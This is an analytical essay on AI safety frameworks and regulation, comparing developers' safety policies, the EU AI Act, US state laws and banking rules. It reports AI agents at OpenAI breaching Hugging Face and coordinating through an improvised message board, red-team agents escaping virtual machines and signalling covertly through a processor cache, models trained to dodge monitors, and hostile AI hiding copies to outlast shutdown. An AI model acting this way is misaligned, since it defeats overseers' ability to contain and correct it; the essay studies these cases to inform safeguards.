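Early access also creates risks. In November, Anthropic had still not made public about 30,000 of the findings on its list. Some were duplicates or mistakes, but a thief who stole the rest would have a useful guide to unrepaired software. Each new partner is also another place where an intruder might gain access to the model. If each partner had a 0.5% chance a year of letting that happen, independently of the others, the yearly chance of at least one such failure would be about 22% with 50 partners and about 63% with 200. Anthropic could at least cut off the intruder's access.

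### When a capability finding changes the limits

Capability thresholds can also make the complex-systems safeguards more useful, because they provide a reason to change a limit. In August, for example, OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly and restricted its network access before confirming that the model was Critical.

A fixed limit becomes weaker as models improve. Suppose an old agent needed five actions to copy a customer's records and a new one needs only one. Under a cap of 10 actions a minute, the old agent could copy two customers' records a minute, while the new one can copy ten. The operator would have to lower the cap to two actions a minute to restore the old protection.

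This works only if the finding reaches whoever sets the limit. OpenAI controlled both the tests and the environment Astra ran in, but a bank that rents a model from a developer may not learn that an update has made the model much better at hacking. The developer could solve this fairly easily by sending customers new recommended limits with each update, but the bank would also have to apply them before connecting the new version to its payment system.

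A finding about one model may also be a poor guide to what a group of agents can do. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring the group itself, by tracking the hardest tasks that agents can solve together but not alone, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents are forming a stable, closely connected core. An operator could then slow or separate the agents when one of these measures rose sharply. This would combine a capability threshold with decoupling, and might have helped against OpenAI's agents in July.

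### Alignment makes monitoring easier

Better alignment leaves other safeguards with fewer harmful attempts to stop. It can also help them stop a larger share, because staff have limited time to examine what monitors flag. Suppose agents make 1,000 harmful attempts a day and monitors flag all of them, but staff can examine only 200, leaving 800 unexamined. If better training halves the number of attempts, 300 go unexamined, a fall of more than 60%. If it reduces them to 200, staff can examine every one.

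This assumes that better training removes difficult cases as readily as easy ones. Training may mostly remove clumsy misbehaviour and leave the attempts that a model hides well. The monitors would then have fewer cases to catch but would miss a higher share of them. Several months with few detected cases could also encourage the complacency that Sagan describes, so developers need to keep testing the monitors with planted examples of misbehaviour.

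A developer can also undermine its monitors by training a model to avoid their alarms. The number of alarms would fall whether the model learned to behave well or learned to misbehave in ways the monitors do not recognise. Developers are therefore safer if they keep at least one monitor out of training and use it only for checking.

### Choosing a response by the type of failure

Some measures work well against one kind of failure and badly against another. Gruetzemacher applies this idea to "loss of control", using the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

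Where regaining control would be impossible, people can only prepare in advance. Gruetzemacher suggests physical shutdown switches for energy infrastructure, under human control, so that even a very intelligent system could not bypass them with software alone. He divides the other cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI system deliberately resists human control, and accidental ones, which arise from how systems interact or from people's dependence on them.

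He recommends circuit breakers that allow a quick restart for accidental cases, because the danger should stop once people break the links that sustain it. For adversarial cases, he recommends increasingly severe steps, from closer monitoring and isolation to shutting down networks and, in the most extreme case, power supplies. People would keep each step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone, because a hostile system might hide a copy of itself and wait for the network to return.

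Gruetzemacher sorts accidental cases by two measures. The first combines the speed of events with how tightly the systems are coupled. The second is entrenchment, or how deeply AI is built into the infrastructure people rely on. The last column below goes beyond his general advice and lists safeguards that seem to fit each case.

| Type of accidental failure | Speed and coupling | Entrenchment | Measures that seem to fit |
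|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade: AI systems react to one another faster than people can follow | High | Low | Circuit breakers and rate limits |
| Emergent dynamics: AI systems reinforce each other's behaviour across several kinds of infrastructure | High | High | Breakers that isolate one section at a time, with backups ready |
| Slow capture: people gradually lose the skills and authority to manage without AI | Low | High | Keeping people in practice, and limiting dependence on AI |
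| Partial loss of oversight, with an easy way back | Low | Low | Ordinary monitoring and repair |

Circuit breakers are recommended for accidental failures, but they work least well against slow capture, because only a sudden change trips them and slow capture takes years. By the time anyone noticed, switching off the AI might do more harm than leaving it on, because few people would remember how to do its work.

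The larger difficulty is telling an accident from an adversary as events unfold. The July attack was much too small to count as loss of control under this definition, but it shows how a quick restart can fail. When OpenAI accidentally erased the agents' notes, it broke the link between them, but they still tended to look for another one, and they had a new message board a day after the tests resumed.

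Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a limited "safe mode" until people have checked that the threat is gone. That seems a good default for both types of failure, though it gives up some of the speed that makes circuit breakers attractive. He largely leaves detection and verification out of his plan, so he doesn't explain how the people in charge would tell which type they faced.

Resilience can make drastic responses easier to use. Leaders are more likely to approve an emergency shutdown if they know that hospitals have power and shops have food for the next few weeks. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing food, medicine and power supplies for a shutdown as well as for an attack. This is perhaps the clearest case of a complex-systems measure supporting a capability-centred one, since a threat to switch off a dangerous AI system isn't credible if society can't survive without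 the infrastructure the system runs on.

Other measures, such as DNA screening and a model's refusals, have little effect on each other. The table lists the main pairs and the conditions that matter most for each.

| Pair of measures | Relation | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Central command and local authority | Conflict | Mild if stopping is harmless and a central team controls the restart |
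| One well-tested model and several different ones | Conflict | Variety makes total failure less likely only if the models share few failures |
| Context for monitors and least privilege | Conflict | Smaller if the monitor can read but not act, and keeps little data |
| Rate limits and automated defence | Conflict | Smaller if the defender gets a higher limit for actions that people can undo |
| Early access for defenders and nonproliferation | Conflict | Smaller if partners are secure and the developer can withdraw access |
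| Quick-reset circuit breakers and containment of a hostile AI | Conflict | Smaller if systems restart in a safe mode until people have checked them |
| Temporary restriction and patching | Support | People must install repairs during the delay |
| Capability thresholds and isolation or rate limits | Support | The finding must reach whoever sets the limits, before the model goes into use |
| Alignment and monitoring | Support | The developer must not train the model to avoid every monitor's alarms |
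| Backup supplies and emergency shutdown | Support | The backups must work without the systems that people shut down |
| Model refusals and DNA screening | Independent | Only while AI does not help buyers disguise their orders |
| Retry limits at a bank and export controls on chips | Independent | The bank's agents can form a loop whoever else has powerful AI |

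## Which framing the developers' safety policies follow

A developer can combine both kinds of safeguard, but its published policy shows which dangers it has committed to look for. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are all mainly capability-centred. OpenAI changed its practice considerably in the second half of 2026 and now uses several measures that complex-systems thinkers recommend, though mainly to contain very capable models.

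### The four policies compared

The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to date from April 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reached its third version in February 2026, and the company has revised it since. The table describes Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework as they stood in 2025, and either company may have changed its policy since then.

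| Developer | What people assess | What triggers action | Where the measures act | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | A model's abilities in three areas | A High or Critical capability level | On the model, access to it and the security around it | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| **Anthropic** | Its models, and the pace of its own AI research | Capability thresholds, plus a regular Risk Report | On the model and on how people use it | A strong argument that the remaining risk is low |
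| **Google DeepMind (2025)** | A model's abilities | A "Critical Capability Level" | On the model's release and the security of its weights | A safety case showing that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| **Meta (2025)** | Whether a model would enable a specified catastrophe | A High or Critical risk level | On development and release | Preventing the catastrophe |

Meta's policy is a little harder to classify than Google DeepMind's. It starts with a catastrophe and works back to its causes, much as systems-safety engineers start with hazards. But Meta then considers what one model would add, which is a capability-centred question.

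Developers also draw on each other's policies. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that Meta's policy partly informed its criteria for choosing risks, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Borrowing good ideas is sensible, but it may also lead companies to overlook the same dangers.

The classification is most debatable for AI systems that improve AI. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement can be reached in two ways. One is a research agent better than any human scientist, which is plainly an ability of a model. The other is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. This second criterion describes a whole laboratory, including its staff, computers and models, and a laboratory could meet it with many good models and no superhuman one.

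Anthropic has already crossed one such threshold as a company, apparently without any one model having crossed it. The threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

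It makes sense to rely partly on expectations because a measured average is slow to reflect a sudden change. Suppose a company measures its pace as an average over the past 12 months, and the pace suddenly doubles. Three months later, the average has risen by only 25% ((9 × 1 + 3 × 2) ÷ 12 = 1.25). The average takes a year to show the full doubling, and by then the company has made two years' progress at the old pace. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic admits that it has not always recognised such accelerations immediately. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that an outside check by METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before.

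The choice of what to assess for these thresholds therefore fits the complex-systems account. The concern behind them is still capability-centred, because faster research matters mainly if it produces dangerous models before anyone has safeguards for them.

### Why slow harm falls outside OpenAI's framework

OpenAI tracks an area of ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The right-hand column applies them to an invented example in which criminals use AI for fraud that costs the world an extra $3 billion a month. Over ten years this adds up to $360 billion, which is in the range OpenAI counts as severe.

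| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Growing AI fraud |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | People can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Met |
| **Measurable** | Tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for the harm | Perhaps met, by tests of impersonation |
| **Severe** | A plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale OpenAI calls severe | Met, if people add up the years |
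| **Net new** | Nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of about 2021 | Probably met, because of the scale |
| **Instantaneous or irremediable** | Once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Not met |

The fraud meets neither half of the last criterion. The harm in any single month is not severe, and people can still respond to it every month, for example by tightening checks at banks or arresting the criminals. A harm that grows slowly will usually fail to meet the criterion in the same way until very late.

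A slow harm could still qualify if it were heading towards irreversible damage, such as the loss of skills that nobody could relearn in time. OpenAI would have to be convinced of that while remedies still existed. This would be difficult because Kasirzadeh cannot say where the critical point for accumulated damage lies, and clear evidence might come too late for the safeguards to help.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that slow harms leave time for courts, legislators and other companies to respond, so its strictest policy should concentrate on faster harms. It also has other safety work for lesser harms. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. These measures address part of Kasirzadeh's story of 2040, in which manipulation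 is one of the slow pressures.

This reply works less well when several companies contribute to the same harm. If ten developers' models each accounted for a tenth of the fraud, each developer would be responsible for $36 billion, well short of hundreds of billions. Every company could then apply its criteria honestly and find nothing to track.

A sudden cascade between banks would meet the last criterion but, like the loop of retries at the bank, would probably fail the measurement criterion. OpenAI also lists "Research Categories" for risks that do not yet meet all five criteria, but these too are abilities of a model, such as replicating itself or carrying out a long attack without human direction.

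OpenAI's framework does include a little on societal resilience. The company undertakes to contribute to better tools and policies for cyberdefence at the High level for cybersecurity, and to pandemic preparedness at the Critical level for biology. A finding about a model triggers both commitments.

### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

In the weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI cut many of the connections that had made the attack possible. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused some research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then introduced stricter job and network isolation and continuous security testing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) adds that OpenAI now uses AI models to search its own systems for excessive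 permissions and "unintended connections between systems". The service that the July agents turned into a message board was one such connection.

OpenAI paused training twice. In August it began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning meant for products. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, after a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

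Before training resumed, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes their three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, and should keep records of agents' actions that the agents cannot alter. They should also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automatic graders, so that training does not teach the model to write reasoning that scores well. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow all of them and still release a model without a safety case.

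OpenAI restarted training on 1 October without internet access. Agents still need to practise using the web, so OpenAI built an "offline world" of stored pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Agents may communicate only with other authorised agents. OpenAI had its own agents attack the new arrangement, and they found ways out of the virtual machines, simulated computers meant to keep an agent away from the real one. They also found a way to pass messages through a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. One agent changed the cache's contents, and another read the message by timing how long data took to load.

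OpenAI fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and added checks for attempts to collaborate. Decoupling agents is difficult because messages can pass through channels nobody intended for that purpose, such as the cache. Agents on separate networks can still share a processor.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a circuit breaker that OpenAI added in November. Each research job gets an ID number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If a monitor or a person orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. Any research job that uses agents must be linked to an approved safety case, which gives the September guidelines much more effect in practice.

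OpenAI put the breaker in the shared software that runs the models because research jobs vary widely and their code changes often. Researchers therefore do not have to add an off switch to each new experiment. If Control Room fails, the system refuses all requests. OpenAI uses different systems to withdraw its public products.

OpenAI hopes to reduce the 35-second delay after an order to stop to zero, but detecting problems faster would probably do more good. If a job runs 1,000 agents and each acts once every 10 seconds, they can take another 3,500 actions during that delay. They could take 180,000 in the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for its monitoring system to raise an alert.

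### New safeguards under an old framework

On 18 November OpenAI grouped these measures into four protective layers: alignment, sandboxing (keeping a model inside a restricted environment), safeguards that block particular actions, and monitoring. The company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's alignment. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. For now, OpenAI considers it responsible to train frontier models with "no live internet access".

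The isolation weakens once a model starts useful work. ITHome notes that models in internal use can reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then depends more on alignment, blocking safeguards and real-time monitoring. Decoupling is therefore strongest where the model is least useful. Tomašev and colleagues found the same difficulty in separating agent markets from the outside world.

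OpenAI does not seem to have published a new framework for its new practices. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. Constantin (2026) also reports the rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But OpenAI rated Astra under the existing framework on 1 September, and at the end of that month it was still working on a document to codify its training practices. The November account describes the layers but does not replace the thresholds.

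OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets certain legal duties. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI intends to "continue to use and evolve" alongside it. The governance document is broader in that it also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. But Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that it defines systemic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage "from a single incident". Slow harm would be as hard to fit into that definition as into the five criteria.

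OpenAI has also changed who applies the framework. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its Preparedness team in late July and divided the work on biological and cyber risks among other teams. This may bring safety staff closer to the systems they assess, but it might also make it harder to notice a danger that no single team covers, such as a security problem that arises from the way researchers train a model.

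The best evidence that OpenAI has adopted the complex-systems framing is its rule on communication between agents, which responds to something a group of agents did that a single agent probably could not have done. OpenAI's reasons for keeping training offline also include the security of the internet's infrastructure, which is a condition of society rather than a property of the model. In November it committed to checking whether protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access", so it now considers what a model is connected to as well as what it can do.

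On balance, though, OpenAI has put complex-systems tools inside a capability-centred policy. It isolates frontier models most strictly because they are capable enough to be dangerous, and the five criteria still determine which risks it tracks. A company that fully accepted the complex-systems account would also tighten its controls when, say, 10,000 agents began to share one service, even if they all ran on an old and unremarkable model. OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents would probably help in that case, but its thresholds would not require it to reduce the number of connections.

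This position is fairly reasonable for a developer, which knows much more about its own models than about the banks and hospitals that use them. It is less reasonable inside OpenAI's own laboratory, where the company controls the connections and can count them.

### Anthropic's third version

In earlier versions of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to delay AI development that might be dangerous. Version 3 dropped that promise for cases where a competitor has already released a comparable or better model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic attributed the change to the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

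The new version also separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It also requires regular Risk Reports, and Anthropic wants outside experts without major conflicts of interest to review them.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. He credits the company with admitting the change openly. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. In a second post, thezvi calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. He still expects the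 Risk Reports, and the points at which senior executives and the board can veto a major advance, to have some influence.

The altered pledge makes Anthropic's policy take the wider industry into account, but only as a reason to do less. It also makes each company's safeguards depend on the others'. Suppose four developers each promise to stop developing models with a certain dangerous ability, and each has an independent 10% chance a year of releasing one anyway. If the promises are unconditional, there is a 0.01% chance a year that all four will break them (0.1⁴). If each promise lapses once any rival releases such a model, there is a 34% chance a year that at least one will do so and all four will be free to proceed (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). They might not all proceed, but the least cautious company would have freed the other three from their promises.

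Anthropic argues that stopping unilaterally would do little for safety if a rival's model were already available. This argument is persuasive for misuse, because a criminal could use the rival's model, but it is much weaker for harm that begins inside a developer's own laboratory. OpenAI's agents would have been no less likely to attack Hugging Face if another company had already released a similar model, and every additional developer running such agents adds its own chance of an accident.

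A related clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. These conditions should slow the spread of lower standards, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

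Anthropic has revised version 3 since February. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to how the company reviews and redacts the reports. UA.News reports that the company was considering another update in November, to keep people in control of developing its most advanced models. Anthropic does not currently expect that Claude could safely design its successors without meaningful human oversight.

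The August report shows what Anthropic accepts as evidence of safety. Its argument about misalignment includes claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in every context is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also makes claims about how likely monitoring and other safeguards are to prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment exists. This argument is close to a safety case, and nearly all of it is about the properties of Anthropic's models and how the company uses them. The report also includes a review by Claude, which could share the blind spots of the models it is assessing.

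The Roadmap measures success in a similar way. One goal was to build an automated system that could find ways past Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of people who had searched for them in return for rewards. In February the company had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The target is clear and useful, but it concerns preventing misuse of a model rather than how well a city would cope with an outbreak.

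In one respect, version 3 suits the complex-systems account better than a threshold does. Thezvi says Anthropic plans a Risk Report every three to six months, so the company has to review its overall risk even when no model has just gained a new ability. Regular reports are well suited to noticing gradual increases in risk, but Anthropic would have to include measures that show them, such as the number of essential services that depend on Claude.

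### Other companies' agents, shared suppliers and recovery

None of the four policies sets a threshold for interactions between agents from different companies. OpenAI comes closest with a research category that includes a model "colluding with oversight models", but this concerns a model and the models overseeing it. Its new limits on communication apply to agents in its own research systems. Anthropic's August argument about misalignment focuses mostly on use inside the company, which Anthropic considers more likely to lead to catastrophic harm than use by customers. The thresholds that Google DeepMind and Meta published in 2025 also apply to one developer's model at a time. If the bank in the opening example had bought its three agents from three different companies, each supplier could have followed its policy fully without testing the agents together.

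Developers pay somewhat more attention to shared suppliers in practice than in their policies. When OpenAI locked down Astra in August, it also planned to give outside testers guidance and security measures for evaluating the model safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). That might have helped with a fault like the one at Irregular. OpenAI also reported the flaws it found in several virtual machines, which could protect other companies that use the same software. Greg Brockman has asked laboratories, security companies and software maintainers to share fixes so that one organisation's discovery can help the others. These steps are useful but depend on goodwill. None of the policies seems to require a developer to find out which of its safeguards depend on a supplier that its rivals also use.

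The last of the five criteria in OpenAI's framework excludes a slow harm if people could feasibly repair it, so the possibility of recovery counts as a reason not to track the risk. But the criteria do not cover whether anyone has prepared to make the repairs. Anthropic's August report similarly assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

OpenAI has done more to help people learn from incidents. Its governance document covers incident response, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes how any employee can report suspected misbehaviour by a model. OpenAI will disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. More complex cases can take longer, especially if they involve other organisations. Incidents that spread beyond OpenAI therefore have the loosest deadline, although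 the other organisations may need the information to protect themselves.

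## Which framing laws and regulators follow

A bank that buys three AI agents from three suppliers cannot count on the suppliers' policies to prevent a loop between the agents, so it matters whether the law requires anyone to check for one. The laws written for the most advanced AI models, in the European Union and in American states, mostly follow the capability-centred account. Rules closer to the complex-systems account exist mainly in older fields such as banking supervision, and lawmakers did not write them with AI agents in mind.

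### "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to, for example, public health or security. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from a model to the products that companies build on it. In finance, by contrast, systemic risk usually means the danger that one failure will spread until the whole system stops working.

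Three ordinary agents reacting to one another would not meet the first condition, however much damage they did. Kolt and colleagues criticise the definition for largely ignoring the unpredictable, cascading nature of risk in connected systems. Their criticism is slightly too strong, because they quote only the definition's list of harms and omit its words about the value chain. But those words cover a fault that spreads in one direction, from one model to many products, rather than a feedback loop between products built on different models.

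The Act's introductory text comes closer to the complex-systems view. Recital 110 mentions the effects of interaction between systems and the risk of a "chain reaction" that could affect an entire city. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they do not create duties.

The Act relies on computing power to identify the models it covers. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version of July 2026, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Engineers often estimate the total for a language model as

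training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the numbers the model learns and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and fall just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens it would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ and fall above it.

A developer can do this sum before training begins, which is a great advantage in a legal trigger. But it measures the computation used in training rather than what the model can do. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold may do what once took a much larger one, so the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for regulators to adjust the threshold and add tests of capability. The threshold also applies to each model separately, so if the bank's three agents ran on three models trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations each, the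 presumption would apply to none of them.

The Commission can also designate a model itself, and may consider how many people depend on the model. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, a model counts as having a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Of the Act's rules for models, this is the closest to a complex-systems trigger. But the threshold would miss a model used only by Europe's 40 largest banks, which is more worrying than one used by 10,000 hairdressers, so the Commission would have to use its other criteria to designate it. Designating a model for its reach is also puzzling, because its developer must then look for systemic risks, which the Act defines by capability.

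### The risks named in the Code of Practice

A voluntary code, dated 10 July 2025 in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, sets out how developers of these models can meet their duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They repeatedly assess and reduce each risk until it reaches an acceptable level. All four risks start from something a model might do or help a person do.

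The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also sets out how developers should identify other systemic risks. Such a risk must be linked to high-impact capabilities. Its potential to set off chain reactions is only a "contributing" characteristic, which may strengthen the case for including it. The Code lists collusion, conflict and poor coordination between AI systems among the possible sources of risk. A developer could therefore study how its model might contribute to a banking cascade, but such a cascade is not among the four risks it must always assess.

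The Code is better suited to slow harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework because speed and irreversibility are contributing characteristics under it, not requirements. The growing AI fraud that did not meet OpenAI's last criterion could count as a systemic risk in Europe if a developer could link it to high-impact capabilities.

The Code's reporting deadlines also fit the complex-systems account. In the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer has two days to report that its model was involved, even indirectly, in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harms. The Code therefore sets its shortest deadline for the incidents most likely to spread, whereas OpenAI's own disclosure policy sets its loosest deadline for them.

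However, the time limit starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must also document how its model fits into other companies' systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". In the bank's second failure, each supplier might see only normal use of its own model. The word "irreversible" could exclude that failure anyway, since the bank eventually paid the wages.

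### Redundancy as an option

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of certain products, as well as systems used in eight listed areas such as education and justice. The wording of these rules is much closer to the complex-systems account. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, particularly those that come from interaction with people or other systems. It lets developers achieve robustness through redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans, but they can comply without a backup if they make the system robust enough in another way.

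The article also covers feedback loops, but only those in which a system that keeps learning might take in its own biased output. The bank's loop of retries did not require any agent to learn.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that only high-risk systems have to meet these requirements. The bank's screening agent probably would not qualify, because the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for fraud detection. The EU has also postponed the requirements to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

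Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly relies on three assumptions: that people can draw a boundary around an AI system, that its risks stay fairly stable after release, and that everyone's role is clear. They illustrate the problem with these assumptions using a vending machine that Anthropic asked Claude to run in its office. A later version, in which a second agent acted as chief executive, did much better there. When the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The losses were trivial, but an assessment at Anthropic's office would have been a poor guide to how the system behaved at the newspaper.

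### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

The law is meant to protect people from catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, and in which a model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. If agents at several banks reacted to one another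 and caused $5 billion of damage, the incident would exceed the financial threshold but fall outside the definition, because no agent had done any of these things.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state put the new oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, whose staff already examine banks. That experience could help them notice shared dependencies, though the Act's duties still start with a single developer's models.

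*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes American state AI laws as requiring reporting, assessment or disclosure. These laws do not give officials the power to interrupt a running system.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that the accord is legally unenforceable. These measures could fit either the capability-centred or the complex-systems account, because an auditor could look for dangerous capabilities or for shared suppliers. But an auditor who saw only OpenAI's contracts would not learn that three of its rivals had hired the same contractor for hacking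 tests.

### Banks and essential services

Financial supervisors start from firms' dependence on shared AI suppliers and models, which can create risks even when no model is exceptionally capable. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* in 2025. It treats reliance on a few AI suppliers as a threat to financial stability, and finds that most authorities are at an early stage of monitoring and lack comparable data. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks at once.

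The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets binding rules on technology suppliers to finance. All but the smallest financial firms must maintain redundant computing capacity, whereas the AI Act only allows redundancy. Firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, consider whether a new contract would make them too dependent on one supplier, and plan how to leave any supplier that supports a critical function.

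European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. They consider how badly its failure would disrupt finance, how many important firms use it and how easily those firms could replace it. In November 2025 they named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, but a bank may well use their models through a cloud company that was.

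A separate EU directive on critical entities applies a similar approach to services such as energy, water and health. Organisations that a government identifies as critical must prepare to maintain their services during a disruption and restore them afterwards, whatever the cause. A water company that relied on an AI system would have to plan for losing it even if no law classed the system as dangerous.

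Nagaraj and Lee give an economic reason to make such preparations compulsory. In their model, firms that can infect one another spend too little on prevention, because each pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a second AI model costs a bank €1 million a year and saves it €600,000 in expected losses, while saving other banks €2 million. The bank won't buy the second model, although the banks as a group would gain €1.6 million if it did.

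DORA mainly aims to keep technology secure and available. This leaves an important gap for AI, because a shared model can give every bank the same bad lending advice without interrupting service.

| Rules | What people assess | What triggers a duty | Where the measures act | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, most advanced models** | A model | High-impact capabilities, which regulators presume above 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Mostly on the model and its security | An acceptable level for each systemic risk |
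| **AI Act, high-risk systems** | An AI system | Its intended use | On the system's design and human oversight | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and security |
| **California's SB 53** | A developer's most advanced models | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for large companies | On what the developer publishes and reports | Disclosure of how the developer manages catastrophic risk |
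| **DORA** | A financial firm's technology and suppliers | Operating as a financial firm; for suppliers, the financial system's dependence on them | On backups, contracts and exit plans | Critical services that continue or recover quickly |

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt and colleagues set out three principles for regulating AI as a complex system. The first is to act early and on a large enough scale. They compare AI failures with a pandemic, in which closing borders helps most before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. If officials wait for full information, closing borders may no longer work. Scale matters because people may be unable to check a widely used trading tool everywhere it operates, so regulators may need automated oversight despite its risks.

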